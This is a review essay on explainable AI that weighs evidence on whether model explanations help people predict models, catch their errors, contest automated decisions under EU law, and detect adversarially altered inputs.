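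Hiding the class names, so that "dentist" becomes "Class 1", prevents the reader from solving the task directly but creates a different shortcut. Poché and colleagues devised an empty explanation that gives only the original class name. It reveals nothing about how the classifier works, yet it outscored every real method because readers could learn from it what "Class 1" meant. The researchers recommend including such an explanation in any test of this kind to measure how much of a method's score comes from revealing the class names. They also recommend using more cases in which the classifier is wrong and several different models as readers.

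The same doubt applies to the large gains from step-by-step reasoning. It applies less to the results of Mayne and colleagues, who compared a model's explanations with other models' explanations of the same answers. General knowledge of the task should have helped equally in both conditions. Until someone runs these comparisons with people, the best human evidence on self-explanations is the study of 28 students, which found almost no benefit.

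### When an explanation helps

In the human studies that had a comparison without explanations, results ranged from a gain of about 21 points to a loss of about 6, both with Grad-CAM, on the husky and fox tasks respectively. The table gives one method for each task. For the image tasks of Colin and colleagues, that method is SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. It was the only method that helped significantly with both huskies and leaves.

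| Study | What participants predicted | Explanation | Right without it | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues | Husky or wolf | SmoothGrad | 61.6% | +12.4 |
| Hase and Bansal | Income, from a census record | LIME | 70.7% | +11.3 |
| Colin and colleagues | Plant family, from a leaf | SmoothGrad | 75.2% | +9.8 |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | Cat or horse in a photograph | Relevance maps | 55.1% | +5.6 |
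| Hong and Roth | GPT-4's yes or no | Self-explanation | 61.4% | +2.0 |
| Hase and Bansal | Tone of a film review | LIME | 62.7% | +1.0 |
| Colin and colleagues | Kit fox or red fox | SmoothGrad | 59.9% | −4.4 |

Participants started at about the same level on huskies, film reviews and foxes, but the explanations helped only with the huskies, so room for improvement does not explain the order. A better guess is that an explanation helps when it points to something that will appear again in the next case and mean the same thing there. Snow means the same thing in every photograph, as does a census column in every row. The words of one film review mostly don't appear in the next, and the effect of those that do depends on the words around them. This would also explain why whole sentences worked better than single words, and why students could use a self-explanation that stated a general criterion.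 It is a guess from seven results, and the studies differ in many other ways.

Complexity also affects how well people can predict a model. The husky model relied on one cue. A table with a few columns is easier to learn than an image with thousands of pixels. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,250 lay people in which participants predicted a simple model better when it had two features than when it had eight. Technical training may matter less than one would expect. The gains on huskies and leaves came from ordinary online workers after a few minutes' practice, which is the best evidence here that explanations make models accessible to non-experts. But no study compared trained and untrained people on the same test, and the comprehension check in the wine and mushroom study suggests that a large minority of the public would struggle with anything more demanding than a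 heat map.

Finally, an explanation can only help people predict outputs they would not have guessed without it. The controlled studies deliberately used many cases in which the model was wrong. In ordinary use, if a model is right 95% of the time on questions its users could answer themselves, they can already predict 95% of its outputs, so an explanation can add at most 5 percentage points. With models as the readers, Poché and colleagues found the clearest gains on a task that was hard to guess, sorting comments by closely related emotions such as anger and annoyance. A task can also be too hard, as with the foxes, where people could not see the relevant difference even after a heat map had shown them where to look. Explanations seem to help most when a model relies on something its users would not have thought of but can recognise once they see it.

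## Do explanations help people notice when a model is wrong?

People who use a model's advice need to decide whether to accept it. An explanation helps with that decision if it leads them to accept the model's right answers and reject its wrong ones. They rarely need to predict the model's output, since they can see it, and being able to predict it wouldn't tell them whether it is right. A loan officer might correctly guess every score that a lending model produces and still have no idea which applicants will repay.

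Studies often conflate four things: feeling that one understands a model, understanding it, trusting it, and relying on it only when it is right. Researchers measure trust and the feeling of understanding with ratings, and they measure actual understanding by testing whether people can predict the model's output. Measuring reliance requires comparing what people do when the model is right with what they do when it is wrong. A person can have one of the four without another. For example, most people trust a pocket calculator without understanding it, and someone who distrusts a model may still follow its advice because they have no better idea.

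*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the share of a model's wrong outputs that people accept. Underreliance is rejecting correct outputs.

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Model is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

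Overall accuracy can hide what happens in these four cells. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is right in a share $a$ of cases, and people accept a share $h$ of its right outputs and a share $o$ of its wrong ones. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=a\,h+(1-a)(1-o).$$

An explanation may just make people agree with the model more often, whether the model is right or wrong. If $h$ and $o$ both rise by 10 percentage points, people's accuracy changes by $(2a-1)\times 10$ points. For a model that is right 87% of the time, that is a gain of 7.4 points, even though people are no better at noticing errors.

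This problem affects much of the early evidence in favour of explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) reviews studies in which people made better decisions with a model and its explanations than they did alone. In each study, they would have done better still by always accepting the model's answer. In a study of fake reviews, for example, people alone were right 51% of the time, the model 87%, and people with the model and its explanations 75%.

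### The feeling of understanding

People tend to think they understand how things work better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in people without technical training who were reading additive explanations of single predictions, the kind that LIME and SHAP produce. Participants' sense of understanding fell when the researchers examined it. People who rate their understanding straight after reading an explanation are therefore likely to rate it too high.

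The illusion may be worst among novices, the people explanations are supposed to help most. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, cites a study in which AI novices gained less from explanations than experts did and were more prone to illusory satisfaction. Research that relies on ratings is therefore hard to interpret. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) had a language model describe explanation charts in words, and suggests that the text may be most valuable to readers with the least experience of such charts. But it measured perceived understanding and perceived trust, and a novice under the illusion would rate both highly.

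*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) shows that people can feel they understand how a model reached its answer when they don't. Participants saw answers from the language model DeepSeek R1 to difficult science and maths problems. Some also saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it generated on the way to the answer. Others saw an argument for the answer that a different model had written afterwards. Participants said that 83% of the arguments and 56.5% of the traces helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although the model that wrote the arguments had no part in producing the answers. When people found a trace helpful, they judged the answer correct 87% of the time, though only about half of all the answers were correct.

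Explanations can also make people surer of their own decisions without improving them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 master's students solve visual puzzles alone, with a chance to revise their answers after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the AI's answer, but rose slightly after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

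### Accepting advice, right or wrong

Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that people would gain little by always agreeing with it. The model was 84% accurate at judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and 65% accurate on logic questions from a law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 online workers, who earned money for every correct answer. One group saw the model's answer and a confidence figure, and other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME picked out the words that most influenced the model. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for the model's answer, based on a test preparation book. These arguments justified the model's answers but could not have described how it computed them.

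People assisted by the model were more accurate than either people or the model alone on all three tasks, but showing them explanations as well as the model's confidence did not significantly improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with confidence alone and 88% with LIME's highlights added. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations tended to raise accuracy when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong. The model was right on 84% of the beer reviews, so a one-point gain on those was enough to offset a loss of about five points on the rest.

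Book reviews were the exception. When the model was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the confidence figure. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most of the model's mistakes on book reviews were easy enough for most people to spot unaided. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, so a few obvious errors may have made them wary of the model.

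*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern with explanations written by a language model. Participants who saw only the AI's predictions relied on them more when the predictions were right than when they were wrong. Explanations increased reliance overall but made this difference smaller, and accuracy did not improve.

Palod and colleagues got a more encouraging result with people who could not easily check the answers themselves. They gave 125 high school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with the AI's answers, four of them right and four wrong. The participants judged whether each answer was correct.

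| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as in the work of Bansal and colleagues. Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments on both sides really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But in their data, the gap between acceptance of right answers and acceptance of wrong ones widened in every group, and it was as wide with full traces as with arguments on both sides. Full traces increased acceptance of right answers without changing acceptance of wrong ones. Arguments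 on both sides did produce the least overreliance, but with 25 people in each group, the improvement over no explanation, about seven answers in a hundred, could be chance.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing explanations for two answers, either every time or only when the model's confidence was low. In the low-confidence cases, people agreed with the model less often, as intended. Their accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because people who doubted an answer still had to find a better one.

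### Averages over many experiments

The newest meta-analysis of people working with AI, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, which AI agents found, read and coded. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, gave similar figures of 0.64 and 0.23.

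Working with an AI improved people's performance over working alone by more in experiments that provided explanations (p = .002). But this compares different experiments, which may have differed in many other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues tested a number of such features without correcting for the number of tests, and treat the results as hypotheses. Improvement over working alone is also a poor measure of whether people notice the AI's errors, because we would expect it even if explanations merely made people agree more with an AI that was better than they were. The gains were largest where the AI outperformed people.

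A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues addressed the question more directly by comparing AI predictions with and without explanations. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, it found that explanations based on features or rules often did not improve decisions more than the predictions alone did. The meta-analysis predates most research on explanations written by language models, and the more recent comparison addresses the question only indirectly.

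### Making people think first

One possible reason for these results is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't engage with what it says. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested interventions designed to discourage this, which they called cognitive forcing functions, using a task about the nutritional content of photographed meals. One intervention made people wait before the AI's explanation appeared.

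Vasconcelos and colleagues report that these interfaces reduced overreliance, but that people also accepted fewer of the model's right answers. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose the interface its customers preferred could easily end up with the one that led to the most mistakes.

### When checking is cheaper than doing

Vasconcelos and colleagues propose instead that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain from it. In many experiments, checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task. Someone who has to read both a passage and an argument about it might as well answer the question alone, or save the effort and accept the AI's answer. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

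Researchers tested this with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the correct one 80% of the time. It explained each choice by highlighting a path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. The mazes were 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares.

Without explanations, people accepted more wrong answers on the medium mazes than on the small ones. Highlighted paths made no clear difference on small or medium mazes but reduced overreliance on the largest. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction on medium mazes too. They then made the explanation harder to use by writing the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". Overreliance was no lower with this list than with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall,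 and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

These experiments are the best evidence that explanations can help people notice errors, because the researchers varied the effort required themselves and registered most of their predictions in advance. However, the explanations were unusually good, because a valid path proves that an exit is correct no matter how the path was found. A list of influential words doesn't prove that a model has classified a film review correctly, and few decisions about loans or patients come with a proof.

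Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets people verify the answer. They sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation made verification possible. In the five where it did, people and AI together outperformed both people alone and AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did, but performed just as well without explanations. The split is clean, although Fok and Weld classified the tasks when the results were already known. They accept that if the goal is to catch wrong answers, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful to the model. This is a problem for post-hoc explanation, because most methods provide evidence about the model when the user needs evidence about the problem itself.

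Other studies are less consistent with this idea. In a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 100 students each attempted ten visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Students working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the AI was right on six of the ten. Some of the students who had the AI's help saw only its answer, while others also saw an explanation in fluent prose, a heat map, or the probability the model gave to each option.

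When the AI was wrong, students who read the prose explanations rejected its answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities. But each figure comes from only 20 people and 80 answers, and the four kinds of support did not differ significantly in how often students recovered from the AI's errors (p = .055) or in accuracy. The prose and the probabilities also came from different models, which could have made different mistakes. The experiment therefore suggests, but does not establish, that fluent explanations make errors harder to notice.

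The task was hard, so it seems explanations should have helped. Those who think explanations help only when they are easy enough to check can plausibly reply that a verbal description of shapes is hard to check, because the reader has to turn it back into shapes, much as with the written directions for the mazes. But unless someone measures the effort of checking separately, they can always say afterwards that an explanation failed because it was too hard to check.

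A third experiment by Cohen and colleagues is harder to explain away. It used logic questions from the same law school test that Bansal and colleagues used, and the AI was again right 60% of the time.

| What 20 students saw in each group | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from errors | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
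| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the AI's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the AI's explanations helped students both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, and raised their accuracy well above the AI's. Vasconcelos and colleagues had given questions like these as an example of a task where checking an answer takes as much effort as working it out. Perhaps the explanations, which came from ChatGPT-5, laid out the logic clearly enough to make flaws easy to find. The probabilities helped little, because the model often gave high ones to its wrong answers. The gain in accuracy is statistically solid, but the gain in recovery is less certain because Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for both, which looks like a mistake.

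An easy way to check a model's answer helps only if people use it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that explanations and links to sources reduced overreliance in some studies of people using language models to look things up, but few of them inspected the evidence behind the links.

### Annotated brain scans

In one medical study, explanations helped trained people with a realistic task. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees to look for bleeding in 50 CT scans of the head. In separate sessions, each participant read every scan once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Annotated advice reduced underreliance and improved performance and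 confidence, particularly on the more difficult scans that showed bleeding.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the version of the study later published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases. When it was right and came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times what they were without AI. With that help, a reader who would be right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time. Part of this gain must come from the advice itself, because the comparison is with no AI. Reading time did not fall significantly.

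The result fits the idea that explanations help by making advice easier to check, since inspecting a marked spot is quicker than searching a whole scan. But Gaube and colleagues report that doctors accepted more correct advice, not that they caught more errors. They also found that underreliance did more harm than overreliance. The advice was right four times out of five, so there were four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice, and a less accurate AI might have reversed that finding. Still, *Calibrating Reliance*, which covers more than 300 medical professionals in six kinds of diagnosis, also found that neglecting AI advice was more common and more harmful than relying on it too much. An explanation could therefore help such users even if it only makes them more willing to agree.

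Heat maps have helped doctors less than annotations have. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. The pixels that most affect a model's output are not necessarily the ones a surgeon needs to judge whether the output is right.

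## Do explanations help people affected by a decision to understand and contest it?

Unlike a radiologist advised by an AI, someone whose loan application was rejected by a bank's model usually can't overrule it, and may not know what data the bank used. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed three aims for explanations to such a person: to help them understand the decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what they could change to get a better result next time. They argued that none of these requires explaining how the model works internally.

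### The smallest change that would have helped

Their proposal was the counterfactual explanation, such as telling a rejected loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year that £45,000 would have been enough. To find such a statement, one searches for an imaginary applicant who resembles the real one as closely as possible but gets the desired output. With $x$ for the real applicant's data, $f$ for the model and $y'$ for the desired output, the imaginary applicant $x'$ is the solution of

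$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises distance from the real applicant. In practice, one solves for $x'$ with some value of $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggested

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

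where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, meaning the median gap between people's values and the middle value. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people vary a lot on that feature. Adding up absolute changes, instead of their squares, favours solutions that change only a few features, and these are easier to put in a letter.

Suppose a bank scores applicants by subtracting 1.5 times their debts from their income, both in thousands of pounds, and lends to anyone who scores at least 30. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 10 scores 15, and would have got the loan with an income of 45 or with no debts. Distance is calculated by dividing each change by that feature's median absolute deviation and adding the results. If the deviation is 12 for income and 8 for debts, both counterfactuals have a distance of 1.25 (15/12 and 10/8). So do mixtures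 of the two, such as earning 7.5 more and owing 5 less. If the deviation for debts were 10 instead, clearing the debts would have a distance of only 1, and a bank that reported just the closest counterfactual would not mention income, even though its model and the applicant were the same as before.

The main advantage of a counterfactual is that the recipient needs no knowledge of the model. It also makes a more definite claim than a LIME weight, which comes from an approximation. Anyone who can run the model can enter the changed values and see whether the output changes. A counterfactual reveals little about the bank's formula, so the bank has less reason to claim trade secrecy. If the applicant already earns the £45,000 given in the counterfactual, they know that the bank has the wrong income figure and can dispute it. Without the counterfactual, they might have to check tens of thousands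 of records to find the error.

A counterfactual can also reveal discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, using data that tends to produce models biased against Black students. The network would have predicted an average grade for one Black student if they had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white. This is good evidence that the student's race affected the prediction. But the counterfactuals for white students assessed by the same network did not involve race. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race out is therefore no evidence that race didn't matter. They add that fairness is better tested with statistics on many decisions.

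Counterfactuals are less reliable as advice. With a cruder measure of distance, the search produced a counterfactual that required one student to have an impossible grade-point average of −1.6. Even a possible change can have side effects. An applicant who changes jobs to earn more will have spent less time in the job, which a lender may count against them. The bank may also have replaced its model by the time the applicant reapplies. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a company could promise by contract to give the better decision to anyone who meets the stated conditions within a set period. The applicant could then rely on the counterfactual even if the model changed.

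### Too many answers, and some odd ones

The number of valid counterfactuals grows quickly with the number of features. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) used a common type of model on a standard set of German credit records with 20 features per applicant, and found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every person. Wachter and colleagues had recommended giving people several, because they may be unable to act on the closest one. Having several helps applicants who want a loan, but those who suspect discrimination need to know about the ones the bank left out.

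Bordt and colleagues also tested whether counterfactuals that work for one model work for another. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a model built from decision trees also worked for a logistic regression, a simpler model based on a weighted sum. On a breast cancer dataset, one model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature and another had none, though both models had similarly low error rates.

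Some counterfactuals have no support in real data. A model gives an output for every possible input, and its outputs can be arbitrary for inputs unlike anything in its training data. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) calls a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a real training case that the model classified correctly, and the model's output stays the same along the whole path. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region that contains no such case. An applicant who changed their circumstances to match it would get the loan, but no real borrower's record supports that decision, and the model might decide differently after the bank retrained it.

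Laugel and colleagues searched for such pockets around each test case, going only as far as the nearest correctly classified training case with the other outcome. Depending on the data and the model, between 29% and 81% of test cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual within that range. The highest figure came from records used to predict whether US defendants would reoffend. The researchers then ran three existing search methods on the cases where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The share of justified results was as low as 63% on a small set of flower measurements, but 94% to 98% on the defendants' records. So pockets were common, but on the data most like a real decision about people, the search methods rarely returned a counterfactual from one. A bank with access to its own training data could also check for pockets before sending anyone an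 explanation.

### When two methods give different reasons

A company may instead use a feature attribution to tell people which factors mattered most. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal with two explanations, the first showing that the applicant's bankruptcy counted towards refusal and the second that it counted against refusal. An applicant who received the second would not learn that the bankruptcy had hurt them.

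Krishna and colleagues turned what the data scientists told them into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, compares the $k$ highest-scoring features in explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap\text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}.$$

If two lists of five features have three in common, the agreement is 0.6. Stricter versions count a feature only if it also has the same rank in both lists, the same sign, or both.

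One test compared six methods of explaining a neural network that classified defendants as having a high or low risk of reoffending, based on seven features. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had almost no agreement on individual pixels (a correlation of 0.001).

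Explanation methods that disagree can all be right, because they define importance differently. But a person with a rejection letter doesn't know which definition the company chose, and specialists don't have a good way to choose between methods either. When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

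*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare developers some confusion, but it changes the model to suit the explanations. Two methods that agree because of this training could still both be misleading.

### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt and colleagues argue that this freedom of choice makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable whenever the giver and the recipient have opposing interests. A bank that expects a rejected applicant to use its explanation in a complaint would prefer one that is hard to challenge. It can get one without lying, because it chooses the explanation method, the settings, the group of people the applicant is compared with, and the model itself. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ a good deal even where the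 predictions were the same. An outsider would struggle to show that any of these choices was improper, since there is no correct explanation to compare the result with.

Bordt and colleagues argue that the company's explanations would add nothing even if an independent examiner checked them, because the examiner would need to run the model to do so and could then test it directly, for instance by comparing its decisions for men and women.

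This argument is convincing for an examiner looking for discrimination, but less so for a single applicant who has only a letter. The applicant can't run the model, and a test of average fairness would not uncover a typing error in their income. A counterfactual explanation might uncover it, and a bank gains little from hiding an error that loses it a good customer. In many real cases, the two sides are neither in open conflict nor fully cooperating.

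Bordt and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations remain useful when "all parties share a common goal". Their examples are debugging, scientific discovery, and a company that works closely with doctors on a tool to detect skin cancer. Having many explanations to choose from can help in those settings, because everyone wants the most informative one.

### The right to an explanation in European law

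A dispute over a phone contract in Austria shows the problem of opposing interests. A mobile operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The agency gave CK a score that indicated very good credit and told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The Viennese court that later dealt with the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

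That court asked what the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to. Wachter and colleagues had written in 2017 that the regulation contained no legally binding right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held instead that the GDPR gives people subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The Court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. Sending them a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

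The Court did endorse something close to Wachter and colleagues' idea. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says it could be appropriate to tell people how far changes in their personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This partly answers Bordt and colleagues, since the company no longer makes the final decision about what to withhold. The explanation must also describe the procedure "actually applied", so a plausible account of a different procedure would break the law. CK's case suggests that this is hard to enforce, since judges were still working out what the agency had to tell her more than five years after an Austrian court ruled in her favour in 2019.

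According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation, covering decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's part in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, which requires a solely automated decision, Article 86 can also apply when an official or employee makes the final decision.

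It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but amendments took effect on 27 July, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) moves the date for obligations on stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, it has applied since August 2026. But the delayed sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so a company could argue that the right has no effect until those rules apply.

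Legal and technical critics doubt that such rights will achieve much. SmarterArticles discusses three papers from 2026. In one, the legal scholar Łukasz Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Another, a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, finds that research meant to connect law and explainable AI mostly fails to do so. In the third, three researchers in Germany argue that the most popular explanation methods can't, for mathematical reasons, show whether a decision was wrong. This is plausible, since these methods only describe what the model did with an applicant's data. But someone who knows that a bank counted their postcode against them can at least object.

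### Who benefits?

An explanation can also make people less likely to contest a decision. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, reports a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest were told neither.

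| Average score out of 7 | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers present this as good news for the legitimacy of courts, and it may be. Courts benefit directly from more trust and fewer appeals, but losing parties benefit from not appealing only if the ruling was right. They then save the time and money of a hopeless appeal, whereas if the ruling was wrong, they lose the chance to correct an injustice. The average scores do not separate these cases. An explanation that helped people contest decisions would make them less likely to appeal against sound rulings and more likely to appeal against unsound ones. To test this, researchers could put an error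 in half of the rulings and see whether explanations helped people find it.

Participants' feeling that the court respected them accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Respect is valuable in itself, but this finding is a little worrying because a court could convey respect with a courteous explanation that left out the weak point in its ruling. The participants were also only imagining their cases, and people who stood to lose money or their liberty might be harder to reassure.

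In the medical study *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than the physicians were. This supports Wachter and colleagues' view that counterfactuals suit lay people, though people can be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood. The difference may also arise because patients want to know what would have to change, while physicians have to judge whether the diagnosis is right. In one of Wachter and colleagues' examples, a woman is told that her diabetes risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. She might find that clear and satisfying, and still not know whether changing her insulin level would make her less likely to get diabetes.

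## Can explanations expose inputs that have been altered to fool a model?

Finding a counterfactual explanation and attacking a model involve nearly the same search for a small change to an input that alters the output. A rejected loan applicant needs a change they can make, such as clearing a debt, while an attacker needs one that nobody will notice and that makes the output wrong.

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, give a formal definition of what the attacker is looking for. Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an input and $c$ its correct class. The altered input $x'=x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

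$$f(x')\neq c\quad\text{and}\quad\|\delta\|<\epsilon .$$

Here $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the change, and $\epsilon$ is a limit small enough that people can't see the difference. Researchers measure size as $L_0$, the number of altered features; $L_2$, the straight-line distance; or $L_\infty$, the largest change to any one feature. Under $L_\infty$ with $\epsilon=8/255$, an attacker may change every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 steps of brightness. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses in advance which wrong class the model should predict, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

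An altered photograph of a car still looks like a car, so a person can't see that it has been altered. But if the network now outputs "cat", something in the image must have caused that output. Fidel and colleagues draw on a distinction by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues between robust and non-robust features. Wheels and windows are robust, because an attacker can't remove them without visibly changing the picture. Non-robust features are faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the class well in the training data. A small change can erase them or replace them with the patterns of another class. An attacker who has to keep the change small can therefore manipulate only these faint patterns, so the prediction for an altered image should depend on them more than usual.

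If that is right, an altered image that looks normal should still have an abnormal attribution, which a detector could use to reject it. Developers have also tried using explanations during training to make the model harder to fool.

### Three measures of abnormality

Fidel and colleagues compute SHAP scores for the neurons in a network's penultimate layer instead of for pixels, because those neurons respond to high-level features. Each neuron gets one score per class, so a network with 64 such neurons and ten classes yields 640 scores, which together form a "signature". In one example, they altered a picture of a car until the network classed it as a cat. Signatures of ordinary cars had five distinctive rows. The altered car's signature kept two of these rows and gained part of a pattern typical of cats. They suspect that the surviving rows correspond to robust features, though they call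 this speculation. To detect altered images, they trained a second neural network on the signatures of clean and altered images. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they used about 30,000 signatures.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, use a simpler attribution called leave-one-out. It blanks one pixel at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted class $c$ falls:

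$$\phi_i(x)=f_c(x)-f_c(x_{(i)}),$$

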